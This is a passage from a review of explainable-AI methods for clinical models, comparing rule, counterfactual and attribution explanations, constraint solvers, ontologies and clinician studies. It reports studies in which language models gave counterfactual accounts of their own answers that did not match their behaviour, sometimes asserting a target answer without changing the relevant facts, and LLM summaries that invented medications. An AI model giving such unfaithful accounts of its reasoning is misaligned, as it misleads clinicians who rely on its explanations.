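Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, blame many of these problems on the artificial neighbours. A tree can grow what they call phantom branches, which contain only artificial cases. A counterfactual from one may describe a person unlike anyone in the data.

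The LUX method starts with real records close to the patient's and ensures that they include both of the opaque model's outputs. It adds real records from around the decision boundary, and any dense cluster of records that overlaps with those it already has. It creates artificial records only where the opaque model's predictions are uncertain, using SHAP scores to place them toward the boundary. It then trains a decision tree on all these records, searches the branches that predict the other output, and returns the nearest real record there as the counterfactual.

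Bobek and Nalepa compared LUX with LORE, Anchors and EXPLAN on 57 public datasets. For the fidelity of counterfactuals, LUX had an average rank of 2.91 and LORE 1.69, where 3 is the best possible. These ranks don't measure how large the differences in fidelity were. LUX also ranked first for stability, but that lead was not statistically significant.

In a user test, 19 people with basic knowledge of data science used LUX, 12 with graphs of the tree and 7 with text alone. The two groups did about equally well. Their main complaint was that LUX did not explain in enough detail how to interpret its output, although they already knew what rules and decision trees were.

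A real record without errors always describes a possible patient, but relying on real records has drawbacks. The explanation program needs access to patient data, whereas LORE needs only the model and the usual distribution of each value. The nearest real patient may differ in many values, which makes the counterfactual harder to read. A patient with a rare condition may have no close neighbours. Bobek and Nalepa add that LUX needs a lot of time and memory on large datasets, and that its distance measure may work poorly when there are many features.

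*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) presents RaMiCo, a method that extracts rules from the original model without a surrogate. RaMiCo pairs real people for whom the model gives different outputs. It copies one value at a time from the second person to the first and runs the model after each copy. Whenever the output changes, RaMiCo records the old and new values, and it later averages these records into global rules. In the paper's example, the output changes for three people when their ages rise from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33, so the rule is that the output changes when age rises from about 30 to about 35. Each rule also has a plausibility score, which shows how unusual the altered people would be in the real data.

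Every change that RaMiCo records alters the model's output, but the average may not hold for a particular patient. In the ward model, lowering the lactate is enough for anyone with normal breathing and blood pressure, so records from such patients could produce the rule "low risk if lactate falls from about 5 to about 2". This rule is false for the invented patient, who needs two changes. RaMiCo tries only one change at a time, so it would record nothing for this patient, and nobody reading the global rule could tell there was an exception.

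### A rule from one model and a counterfactual from another

Lenatti and colleagues, whose diabetes targets the Canadian clinicians assessed, also presented a preliminary study at the 2022 Medical Informatics Europe conference. It used readable rules to describe people with type 2 diabetes, and counterfactual explanations to recommend small changes in routine measurements that might prevent the disease. People with and without diabetes differed in fasting blood sugar, body mass index and HDL cholesterol. The abstract lists the rules and the recommendations as separate aims and does not attribute them to a single model, so the rules may not explain the recommendations.

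This matters because two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different findings. Suppose that a second ward model ignores lactate and blood pressure and returns high risk whenever the respiratory rate is at least 25. If a developer took the rule from the first model and the counterfactual from the second, the screen would say:

- High risk because lactate is at least 4.
- Low risk if the respiratory rate were 24.

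Each statement is true of the model it came from but not of the other. The first model would still return high risk at a respiratory rate of 24, because the lactate is still 4.5. The second model would return low risk for many patients with a high lactate, so the rule is false for it. No model could behave as both statements describe. A developer can detect this conflict with the duality theorem, because the altered patient still satisfies the rule. Other mixed pairs would pass that test by chance, so the developer also has to record which model produced each part.

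### Checking the explanation against the original model

Anyone who can run the original model can catch many of these errors. Checking a counterfactual example takes one run on the altered values. If the output stays the same, the program can keep searching, for instance by moving the values further past the threshold or trying the next path in the tree. The 2022 version of LORE instead withholds the example, which avoids a false statement but may leave the clinician with no counterfactual when one exists.

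Checking a rule takes more runs of the model. The developer has to vary the patient's other values and count how often the output stays the same, much as Anchors does. A counterfactual rule needs the same kind of test across the region it covers.

The checks also help when explanations vary between runs. Suppose that three runs for the invented patient give these rules:

- Lactate is at least 4.
- Respiratory rate is at least 25 and systolic pressure is below 100.
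- Respiratory rate is at least 25.

The first two are the patient's two exact rules. The third is wrong, since the model predicts low risk for someone with a respiratry rate of 28, a lactate of 1.5 and a pressure of 120. A measure of stability would count all three differences against the method, but only the third rule is an error. Developers often fix the random seed to make a program repeatable. The clinician would then see the same rule every time, but it could be the wrong one.

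The original model returns an output for any numbers it receives, so running it does not identify unrealistic neighbours. A program that draws age and years since diagnosis separately could create a record of a 30-year-old who has had diabetes for 35 years, and RETIPROGRAM would still estimate a risk for that person. The 2022 version of LORE treats features as independent when it alters them, and Guidotti and colleagues suggest adding knowledge about how the features are related. Doctor XAI takes a similar approach for diagnoses, using a medical ontology to create its neighbours.

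### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

Methods such as LORE were designed for tabular data, in which each input has a name and a range of values. A large language model takes free text as input, so a user can ask it what would have to be different about the patient for its answer to change. The reply is usually fluent, but it may not match what the model does when given the changed case.

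Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with six language models and 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, taken from the MedQA collection. After a model answered a question, they chose a different answer as the target. The model then had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, rewrite the question and answer it again. They counted an attempt as valid only if the new answer was the target and the change was plausible and small.

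In one valid attempt, the question was what first dose of the anticoagulant heparin to give a patient weighing 50 kg. The dose was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target answer was 3,000. The model changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In an invalid attempt, the patient was a young man with signs of inflammatory bowel disease. The model changed the patient's sex to female, which was realistic but did not change its answer.

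Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid, and success had little to do with accuracy on the original questions:

| Model | Correct answers | Valid counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

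The most common failure was that the model's answer did not change, which happened in 385 attempts. This resembles a LORE counterfactual that changes the tree's output but not the opaque model's, except that here the language model wrote the explanation of its own behaviour. In 175 attempts the model changed too much of the case, and in 104 it asserted the target answer without changing the relevant facts. The remaining 8 had formatting errors.

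The test itself may have caused some of these failures. Purkayastha and colleagues used the first answer option that differed from the model's own as the target, whether or not a small change could lead to it. For example, if the target in the heparin question had been 30 units, another of the options, the patient would have had to weigh 1 kg. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, also made 837 of the 900 plausibility judgements. MedGemma made the rest, and no clinician checked them. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

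In a second test, Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence about the patient's sex and race to each question without changing the clinical facts. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%), but sex and race may not have caused all of those changes. The added sentence often gave the patient's age as 45, even in a question about a 25-year-old woman, so some cases contradicted themselves. The models also ran at a setting that lets their answers to the same question vary. To separate that variation from the effect of the added sentence, researchers would need to repeat the unchanged questions and count how often the answers change. Counterfactuals from a language model need the same precaution, because a single new answer may differ from the old one by chance.

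## Medical knowledge written as rules and constraints

Programs that reason from written medical rules are older than the explanation methods described so far. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to help doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for information, such as whether a bacterium grew in chains, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After it reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. These explanations were faithful because MYCIN displayed the same rules that it ran.

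A program of this kind can also answer a counterfactual question by running again with altered facts. *Explanation Ontology in Action* (Chari et al., 2020) describes a prototype for type 2 diabetes treatment that shows which guideline reasoning led to a drug recommendation. A clinician can ask what the program would recommend if the patient had a risk factor for cardiovascular disease. The team wrote the example explanations in advance, so the prototype mainly helped them find out what clinicians would ask.

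Most current prediction models contain no written medical rules. Some researchers use written medical knowledge to limit which counterfactuals a program may show for an opaque model. Others use it to shape how a program builds its explanations, and a few still build systems that reach conclusions by applying rules, as MYCIN did.

### Listing the allowed changes

Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine a neural network with answer set programming. In this style of programming, a developer writes down facts and rules, and a program called a solver lists every combination of values that obeys all of them. PACE works as follows:

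1. Turn the person's data into facts and mark the features that cannot change.
2. Have the solver list every allowed version of the person with one changed feature.
3. Run the neural network on each version, and stop if any of them changes the output.
4. If none does, repeat with two changed features, and so on up to a limit.

The method works with any model a developer can run, because the solver uses no information about the network and the rules are not built into the network.

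PACE has not been tried on patients, but its rules are easy to imagine for the invented ward patient, who has a lactate of 4.5, a respiratory rate of 28 and a systolic pressure of 95. Suppose that clinicians agree on what could plausibly change within a few hours:

- Age, sex and past diagnoses stay the same.
- Lactate stays the same or falls by 0.5 or 1.
- Respiratory rate stays the same or falls by 2 or 4.
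- Systolic pressure stays the same or rises by 5 or 10.

The solver first lists six versions with one change each, and the ward model returns high risk for all of them. It then lists twelve versions with two changes each, and the model returns low risk for three: lactate 3.5 with respiratory rate 24, and lactate 3.5 with a pressure of 100 or 105. If the model also used delivered oxygen, the clinicians could add a rule that the oxygen setting must not fall while saturation is below 94%. This would block suggestions to turn down the oxygen of a patient who needs it.

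Iakovets and colleagues tested PACE on the Adult income data, with a neural network that used five features and was 82% accurate. Age and sex were fixed. Education could move one level at a time, occupation could change only between listed pairs of jobs, and weekly hours could change by 5 or 10. These are some of the results for 1,000 people:

| Method | Found a change that altered the output | Counterfactuals that obeyed the rules |
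|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of people who received a counterfactual that was both valid and allowed: 24% with PACE and about 3% with DiCE. But DiCE and the random search did not use the rules. PACE can only return counterfactuals that obey them, so its 100% compliance is guaranteed by design and would be the same even if the rules were bad.

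Some of the changes PACE allows are odd. It allows education level to go down as well as up, so it may propose that a high-school graduate become a non-graduate. The only job change it allows for someone in the protective services, such as a police officer, is a move to the armed forces.

Iakovets and colleagues gave a random search the same rules as the solver to find out what the solver itself contributed. Both methods found a valid change for 29.5% of 200 people. The rules allowed only about 57 versions of each person on average, few enough for a random search to cover well. When the team loosened the rules to allow about 700 versions per person, an exhaustive search succeeded for 76.7% of people, and a random search limited to 80 attempts succeeded for 66.7%. The benefit therefore comes from writing down the rules when there are few options, and a solver starts to matter as the number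 of options grows.

Some evidence also suggests that the rules kept the results realistic. PACE's counterfactuals were closer to real people in the training data than those from an unrestricted search, with an average distance of 0.354 compared with 0.944. Part of this difference is probably because PACE starts from a real person and takes small steps.

### When no allowed change exists

PACE found no counterfactual for 760 of the 1,000 people. In a hypothetical ward example, a patient has a lactate of 9 and the limits allow it to fall only to 8, so the model predicts high risk for every allowed version of the patient.

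If no counterfactual fits the limits and the screen shows a blank space, the clinician may think that the software has failed. "Nothing would lower this patient's risk" would be worse, because it presents a result about the model and the chosen limits as a prognosis. An accurate message would be: "No change within the set limits would give a low-risk output. The limits allow lactate to fall no lower than 8, and the model flags every patient at 4 or above." The second sentence combines a rule explanation with the relevant limit. A program that can produce rule explanations can always display one, even when there is no counterfactual, because the complete list of a patient's findings is enough to determine the output.

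The wording matters even more in prevention, where patients may read the result themselves. Suppose a model labels anyone with a diabetes risk above 20% as high-risk, and the largest weight loss the rules allow would lower a patient's predicted risk from 40% to 25%. No allowed counterfactual exists, but a patient told only that might give up on losing weight. It would be better to show the drop in predicted risk and explain that the model cannot determine how weight loss would affect this particular patient.

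Developers also need to know why a search found no allowed change. PACE searches exhaustively, so an empty result proves that no allowed change exists within its limit on the number of features. But the rules may be too strict. When Iakovets and colleagues switched to the loosest rules they tried, the share of people with a valid change rose from 24.0% to 82.7%, so most of the refusals were due to the rules they had chosen. For someone checking the model, the program could show the nearest counterfactual that breaks a limit, clearly marked as a description of the model and not a treatment target.

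### Counterfactuals from answer-set programs

PACE builds on earlier work by Leopoldo Bertossi. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) presents answer-set programs that change one value after another until the label changes, and extends them with domain knowledge. The classifier can be an opaque model that the program calls or a set of rules inside the program.

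*Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2021) shows how such a program works with a small weather example. The original record describes a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind. The solver finds one counterfactual that changes only the humidity and another that changes the outlook and the wind. The developer can then add a weak constraint, which is a preference that the solver satisfies as far as possible. If this constraint minimizes the number of changes, only the humidity counterfactual remains.

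The program also calculates each value's responsibility score as 1 divided by the number of changes in the smallest counterfactual that involves it. Humidity scores 1. For the invented ward patient, each of the three findings belongs to a counterfactual with two changes, so each scores 1/2. Like the SHAP scores for this patient, these numbers do not show that the lactate was enough by itself.

These programs treat each change as independent of the others. CoGS, the method in Dasgupta's (2025) *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, instead looks for a sequence of steps in which one change can cause another. It uses s(CASP), an answer-set system that Gopal Gupta and colleagues helped to develop. In Dasgupta's example, a bank turns down John's loan application because his credit score is below 600. John cannot raise the score directly, but he can pay off his debts.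 Under a causal rule, this raises his score to 620, and the bank approves the loan. The explanation includes the whole sequence of changes.

A path like this would suit medicine, where a doctor cannot directly set a patient's lactate level but can treat its cause. The difficulty is obtaining the causal rules. CoGS can learn them from data for a user to approve. On the Adult data, it changed a man from "unmarried" to "husband" in one field, and a learned rule then changed his marital status to married. This rule keeps the record consistent, but it isn't causal, because both fields describe the same fact.

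Another risk is that s(CASP) treats the listed causes of something as the only ones, interpreting "if" as "if and only if". If a developer listed only sepsis as a cause of high lactate, the program would conclude that a patient without sepsis cannot have high lactate, although seizures and liver failure can also raise it. Medical knowledge is rarely complete enough for this assumption to be safe without review.

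Dasgupta tested CoGS on credit, income and car data, with four to seven features. Finding each path took one to three seconds, and Dasgupta names computing time as a limitation. For an opaque model, CoGS would first need a rule-based surrogate, so a counterfactual could again change the surrogate's output without changing the model's.

The s(CASP) system can justify its answers, much as MYCIN did when a doctor typed HOW. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2020) describes how s(CASP) turns its reasoning steps into a short justification and lets the developer choose which facts appear. A clinician could then see which rule made each step of a path possible.

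### Building neighbours from a disease ontology

Doctor XAI uses medical knowledge earlier, when it creates the artificial patients from which it learns an explanation. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a neural network that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital stay from the diagnosis codes of past stays. The codes come from ICD-9, an international classification that arranges diseases in a tree. Codes 276.1 and 276.2, for example, are both disorders of fluid and acid balance (276), which belong to a wider group of metabolic disorders.

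Doctor XAI first looks for real patients with similar histories. It measures the similarity of two codes as

2D / (a + b + 2D)

where D is the number of steps from the top of the tree to the nearest category that contains both codes, and a and b are the steps from each code up to that category. For 276.1 and 276.2, D is 3 and both a and b are 1, so the similarity is 6/8 = 0.75. Code 530.1, a disease of the oesophagus, shares only the top of the tree with 276.1, so D and the similarity are 0. A method that ignored the tree would treat all three codes as equally different. Doctor XAI then combines these values to compare whole hospital stays and whole histories.

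Next, it makes artificial neighbours by removing related diagnoses together. If it picks 276.4 in a patient's history, it deletes every code that begins with 276. In an example from Panigutti and colleagues, a patient has seven different codes in three categories. Removing codes individually allows 128 combinations, many of which leave only some of a condition's codes in place, while removing whole categories allows only 8. The method alters the records of similar patients, not those of the patient in question, so the neighbours are more likely to include both of the network's outputs.

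The remaining steps resemble LORE's and produce a rule from a decision tree. In one example, the network predicted a heart attack, and the rule had three conditions:

- The record showed a past coronary angioplasty at least once in the last two visits.
- It showed coronary atherosclerosis at least once in the last two visits.
- It did not show diabetic nerve damage in the last visit.

The screen uses blue for the diagnoses that mattered to the prediction and yellow for diagnoses the patient does not have but which would have changed it. It therefore shows a rule and a simple kind of counterfactual together.

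Panigutti and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 patients with heart conditions. Average fidelity on artificial neighbours was 0.90 with the ontology and 0.80 without it. Trees trained only on the real neighbours did worse, at 0.83 and 0.73. This is good evidence that the ontology helps the tree imitate the network. But a tree with high fidelity on neighbours can still produce many false counterfactuals, as the tests of LORE showed.

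The ontology also does not guarantee that the rule makes medical sense. Diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack, so it is strange that the absence of diabetic nerve damage supports the prediction. This part of the rule might reflect a quirk of the network, the tree or the way hospitals record diagnoses, and the ontology gives no way to tell which.

The program also loses some precision when it turns the tree's thresholds into sentences. The tree scores a diagnosis 0.5 if it appears in the last visit and 0.25 if it appears in the one before, and adds these up. In the example, it requires a score above 0.375 for atherosclerosis. The program rounds this down to 0.25 so that it can write "at least once in the last two visits". This wording is easier to read, but it also covers patients diagnosed only at the earlier visit, whom the tree would send down another branch. Panigutti and colleagues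 also tried the screen with health professionals, mainly to measure their trust in it.

### A lattice of breast-cancer patients

Formal concept analysis derives its structure from patient records instead of a textbook. It starts with a table of patients and yes-or-no attributes and finds every "concept", a group of patients and all the attributes they share. Suppose patients A, B and C all have high-grade tumours, but only A and B have cancer in their lymph nodes ("positive nodes"). One concept contains all three patients and "high grade", and a narrower one contains A and B with "high grade" and "positive nodes". The concepts form a lattice, ordered from general to specific. The narrower concept has only one more attribute than C's, so adding positive nodes is a small change to try in a counterfactual for C.

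*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* uses such a lattice to search for counterfactuals for a random forest. The program uses a path through the lattice to choose which features to change, then moves them toward the average of the target class. After finding a counterfactual, it undoes the changes one at a time and keeps each reversal that preserves the new output. If the search fails three times, the program copies features from the nearest real patient in the target class until the output changes.

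That last step explains the method's perfect validity. All 60 of its counterfactuals changed the output, and they still did when the researchers removed the lattice, or both the lattice and the step that undoes changes. Two older methods that use real patients in the target class also scored 100%. The lattice helped keep explanations short, since the average number of changed features rose from 2.37 to 3.32 without it. Undoing unnecessary changes helped more. Without that step, the average rose to 5.05, but any counterfactual method could add the same step.

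The medical records come from a collection of invasive breast cancers, although the paper describes the two outputs as benign and malignant. The researchers labelled patients using their own rule, which counts a patient as high-risk if the cancer is at stage III or IV, has reached the lymph nodes, has spread further, or lacks all three of the receptors that guide treatment. The listed inputs include all of this information, so the forest's 98% accuracy shows mainly that it relearned the rule. Anyone who wanted to explain the label could read the rule. The inputs also include whether the patient later died, which nobody knows at diagnosis.

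The lattice used only 38 patients and 14 attributes, because the number of concepts grows very quickly. A sample this small could easily miss a rare combination of findings. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the data, with 312 patients in one place and 500 in another. No clinicians judged the explanations, and the paper leaves studies with them to future work. It argues that fewer than three changes suit the way clinicians think, but nobody has tested this for the method.

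### Letting the rules do the reasoning

Cerebral visual impairment is poor vision caused by damaged or abnormally developed visual pathways in the brain and not explained by eye disease alone. No single test can confirm it, so doctors must combine several. In *A Symbolic Inference System for AI Decision Support in Multimodal Assessment*, Miladinović, Biscontin and colleagues (2026) wrote part of this reasoning as a logic program and ran it on the records of 62 children.

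The program finds a child's record compatible with the condition if doctors have judged that eye disease does not explain the problem and the child has at least one of three findings. The findings are abnormal eye movements, a changed visual field, and altered visual evoked potentials, which are the brain's electrical responses to what the eyes see. Each chain from facts through rules to this conclusion is a proof path. A specialist gave the findings weights of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and the program combines them as

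score = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃)

A child with all three findings scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.985. Miladinović and colleagues stress that this score is not a probability, since nobody calibrated the weights against diagnoses.

The program found at least one proof path for 54 of the 62 children (87.1%). Of these, 29 had one path, 19 had two and 6 had three. The 87.1% does not measure accuracy, because there was no independent diagnosis to compare the program's results with. The same two clinicians wrote the rules and reviewed the children's findings, and all 62 children had already met the condition about eye disease. Miladinović and colleagues point out that counting the children with at least one of the three findings also gives 54.

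What the program adds to a count is a record of how each conclusion came about, and this makes counterfactual questions easy to ask. A developer can delete a fact, run the rules again and see whether the conclusion survives. One child, p002, had only the eye-movement finding, so deleting it removes the conclusion. Another, p001, had all three. With the published weights, deletions for p001 work out as follows:

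| Change to the facts about p001 | Paths left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.985 |
| Delete eye movements | 2 | 0.925 |
| Delete eye movements and visual field | 1 | 0.700 |
| Delete all three findings | 0 | No conclusion |
| Delete the judgement about eye disease | 0 | No conclusion |

The duality between rules and changes holds here too. The child has three minimal rules, each combining the judgement about eye disease with one finding, and two minimal change sets, the judgement alone and the three findings together. The most influential fact about p001 is therefore the judgement, which has no weight in the score. It is also a doctor's opinion that already settles much of the diagnosis, so a clinician who doubts the program's conclusion should check that judgement first.

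Deleting a fact and reversing it have different effects. If a developer deletes "evoked potentials altered", the program acts as though nobody had done the test. If the developer replaces it with "evoked potentials normal", another rule applies and flags a conflict between the normal test and the child's other findings. A screen that offers what-if questions has to make clear whether each question deletes a fact or reverses it.

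### An ontology inside a prediction model

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology to improve predictions of which patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, and then to describe those predictions in prose. The researchers started with 18 inputs from intensive-care records, such as age, blood pressure and urine output, then added information from the ontology SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms. A program converted each patient's terms into 32 numbers, chosen so that related terms get similar values, and counted how many terms fell into each broad category.

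The area under the curve rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77 across four types of model, a small but statistically significant gain for all four. Some of the gain may come from information that would not be available in time. The other inputs date from the first 24 hours in intensive care, but the terms may come from billing codes, which hospitals assign after discharge. At the threshold the team used, the most accurate model identified only 18% of the patients who died, even with the ontology.

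A language model writes the explanation as a summary based on SHAP scores, the patient's notes, SNOMED terms and a table of clinical thresholds. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report an average quality score of 0.807 for these summaries, against 0.558 for a plain text version of the SHAP scores. But another language model, not a clinician, judged the quality, and it may well rate fluent prose above a list of scores. The 30 runs also repeated the explanation with the same patient data. The team plans to test the system with health professionals.

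The summaries also had factual errors. Some written by a smaller language model said that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the data showed otherwise. The larger model was more reliable but still added outside information despite instructions not to.

The explanation also does not fully show the medical knowledge that improved the prediction. Nobody can say what each of the 32 numbers means, so the team merged them into a single factor and did not try to explain it in the summary. The summary is an attribution written out in sentences, so NEURON does not provide a rule or a counterfactual.

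### Wrong, outdated and conflicting rules

All these systems depend on somebody having written the knowledge down correctly. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, used two rules to help a neural network predict diabetes in 768 women:

- Body mass index of at least 30 and glucose of at least 126 mg/dL: diabetes.
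- Body mass index of at most 25 and glucose of at most 100 mg/dL: healthy.

A glucose level of 126 is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes from a fasting blood sample, but glucose in this dataset was measured two hours after a sugary drink, when the usual threshold is 200. The lower number may still help predict future diabetes, but it isn't the guideline's diagnostic threshold for that test. Mistaking it for one is easy to do and hard to notice because the rule looks familiar.

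Sirocchi and colleagues used the rules in a way that limits the harm from incorrect ones. During training, they gave a woman's data extra weight if a rule classified her correctly, and the usual weight if the rule gave the wrong answer or none. The network's accuracy rose from 90% to 97% among women whom the rules classified correctly, but overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 76.2% without the rules to 76.5% with them. When the team increased the extra weight too far, accuracy fell below that of the network trained without rules.

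Hard constraints have no such protection. If a rule wrongly forbids a change, PACE will never show that change, and running the prediction model will not reveal the mistake. Measures of success can also miss the mistake. *From engineering principles to healthcare practice* (Domingues, 2026) used guideline rules as "guardrails" and reports that the rate of contraindicated advice fell from 18% to 6% (a 67% reduction, though the paper gives 78%). This figure measures agreement with the rules, so it would look just as good if one of them were wrong.

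Medical knowledge also goes out of date. American hospitals replaced ICD-9 with ICD-10 in 2015, so a hospital using Doctor XAI today would need to rebuild its distances between diagnoses and its diagnosis groups for the newer codes. An outdated treatment threshold is harder to notice than an outdated code because it causes no visible error and the explanations look as plausible as before. Storing a source and a review date with every rule would let a clinician see that a threshold came from a guideline that no longer applies.

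Guidelines for different diseases can also conflict. Suppose that a sepsis rule allows blood pressure to rise only if the patient receives extra fluid, and a heart failure rule forbids extra fluid. If the invented ward patient has both conditions, the solver will discard every version with a higher blood pressure. The clinician would see only "lactate 3.5 and respiratory rate 24", with no sign that two guidelines had ruled out the alternative. Developers could turn one of the rules into a weak constraint, which the solver can break for a penalty, but then someone has to decide which rule the solver may break. That is a clinical decision, so the program should show the conflict to the clinician instead of settling it in advance.

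## Which explanations clinicians understand and prefer

A clinician can understand an explanation and still misunderstand the model. Any doctor or nurse can follow "High risk: lactate is at least 4", but someone who expects the invented patient's alarm to clear at a lactate of 3.9 has overlooked the model's second rule, which would keep the alarm on. Preference also differs from understanding, since a clinician may prefer a neat chart to a more informative rule.

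Researchers can test whether people understand an explanation by asking what it shows, such as which factor has the longest bar. They can test whether people understand the model by asking them to predict its output for a new patient, as the students in the Anchors study did. To measure preferences, they ask people to rate several displays or choose between them. Studies with clinicians mostly ask participants to rate their own understanding. These ratings can mislead, because the person who misread the lactate rule would probably report understanding it perfectly.

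### Three explanations of one ward model

The user study by Brown and colleagues is the most direct comparison of attributions, counterfactuals and rules. They recruited nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. Of the 62 people who started the survey, 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not state a role.

Each participant judged five patients whom the neural network had flagged as high-risk. The team made these cases by altering some values in real records to raise the risk further, and a clinician checked that the cases were realistic. Participants first saw a table of the patient's measurements and ranked the five features they thought best showed that the patient was in danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order, and could change their ranking after each. They also rated their agreement with three statements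 on a scale from −2 to +2: the explanation increased their trust in the model's predictions, it increased their understanding of how the model makes predictions, and they understood the explanation itself.

The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which scores each reading by how far it moves the prediction from the one for a typical patient. The rules came from Anchors. Under one rule, the patient would probably stay in the high-risk group as long as lactate was above 1.4, delivered oxygen above 21%, respiratory rate above 20 and heart rate above 92, each at a stated hour after admission.

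After the five cases, participants rated each type of explanation in general. These are the averages:

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust, during the cases | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased trust, at the end | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Increased understanding of the model, during the cases | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Increased understanding of the model, at the end | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
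| Understood the explanation, during the cases | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Understood the explanation, at the end | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Features ranked differently after each explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Influenced which features seemed important, at the end | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure. During the cases, their lead was statistically significant throughout but was only about 0.2 points on a scale with a four-point range. At the end, only their lead in influence was significant, and rules were rated almost as understandable as attributions.

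The gap is much larger in the written comments. Of the comments on attributions, 15 of 24 were positive, compared with 5 of 25 for rules and 4 of 23 for counterfactuals. Fifteen of the comments on counterfactuals were negative. Some clinicians may have objected to counterfactuals like the one that lowers delivered oxygen.

The study's design favoured attributions in several ways. The attribution display always included the five highest-scoring features, plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient. It showed five to seven features, while the other two displays averaged 3.8. The ranking task also suited attributions, because an attribution is itself a ranking of features by importance. A changed ranking shows that an explanation influenced a participant, but changes for the worse count as much as improvements.

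Brown and colleagues used one method of each type with its default settings, and acknowledge that the results may partly reflect those choices. A rule that refers to the heart rate at exactly 25.8 hours after admission is awkward to read, and a better rule for the same prediction might have scored higher.

The ratings of model understanding are also only participants' own impressions. A clinician could easily read an attribution for the invented ward patient, feel better informed and still make the mistake about the lactate, and none of the study's questions would have revealed it.

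### Who wanted a combination

Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together. Seven of them wanted all three types (attribution, rule and counterfactual), and 11 wanted two. The published totals for each type imply that 5 of those 11 chose attribution with counterfactual, 3 chose attribution with rule, and 3 chose rule with counterfactual. So 10 participants, about a quarter, wanted both a rule and a counterfactual.

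Brown and colleagues conclude that the three types of explanation may complement each other, and recommend attributions as the main explanation with the others as a supplement. But they never showed a combined display, so they did not test whether a combination helps. Participants had seen all three types by the end of each case, but rated them separately. The order in which they saw the types had no significant effect on trust.

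The study also did not measure clinical decisions, such as which treatment to choose or whether to call for help. The model had flagged all five patients. The patients' altered records have no real outcomes, so nobody could check whether the model was right about them.

Most participants wanted short explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred an attribution with only the top few features, and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of the most important conditions to a full rule. Leaving minor features out of an attribution does little harm, but a rule may become false when it loses a condition, as the ward model's second rule does without its blood pressure condition. A developer who wants short rules therefore has to search for them rather than cut down long ones.

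### Displays that combine explanations

In *Bridging the Trust Gap*, Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026) showed clinicians an explanation that combined rules with SHAP scores but contained no counterfactual. They trained a boosted-tree model on 1,014 records to predict risk in pregnancy, and wrote 12 fuzzy rules, based on obstetric guidelines, that give each woman a risk score from 0 to 100. Fourteen health professionals in Bangladesh, all with less than five years' experience, compared three displays for three cases. One combined the fuzzy rules, SHAP scores and the woman's clinical measurements, another had SHAP scores without the rules, and the last had little more than the risk score.

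Participants chose the combined display in 30 of the 42 choices, SHAP alone in 10 and the score in 2. The margin was smallest for the high-risk woman, for whom 8 participants chose the combination and 6 chose SHAP. The combined display contained more information about the patient, so participants may have preferred it for the measurements rather than the rules. The average clarity rating was only about 3 out of 5. The paper reports clarity and trust ratings for each case but not for each display, so the results do not show whether the combination was clearer or more trusted.

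The fuzzy rules also do not explain the model's output. They produce a score that is one of the model's eight inputs, and the other inputs can lead the trees to a different result, so a woman could satisfy a rule for high risk while the model returns low risk. The most influential input overall was a score for regional access to healthcare, which the researchers had generated and added to the records. Clinicians can therefore prefer a display even when its rules do not describe the model and its main factor is partly artificial.

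Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, began by asking clinicians what they want to know. They gave six Dutch paediatricians an invented case of a seven-year-old girl with signs of ADHD and a list of 20 kinds of information, including evidence for and against the diagnosis, similar cases, and the value at which a finding would have led to a different diagnosis. The paediatricians rated how important each kind would be in several situations, such as explaining the diagnosis to a parent who disagrees or receiving a diagnosis from a computer program.

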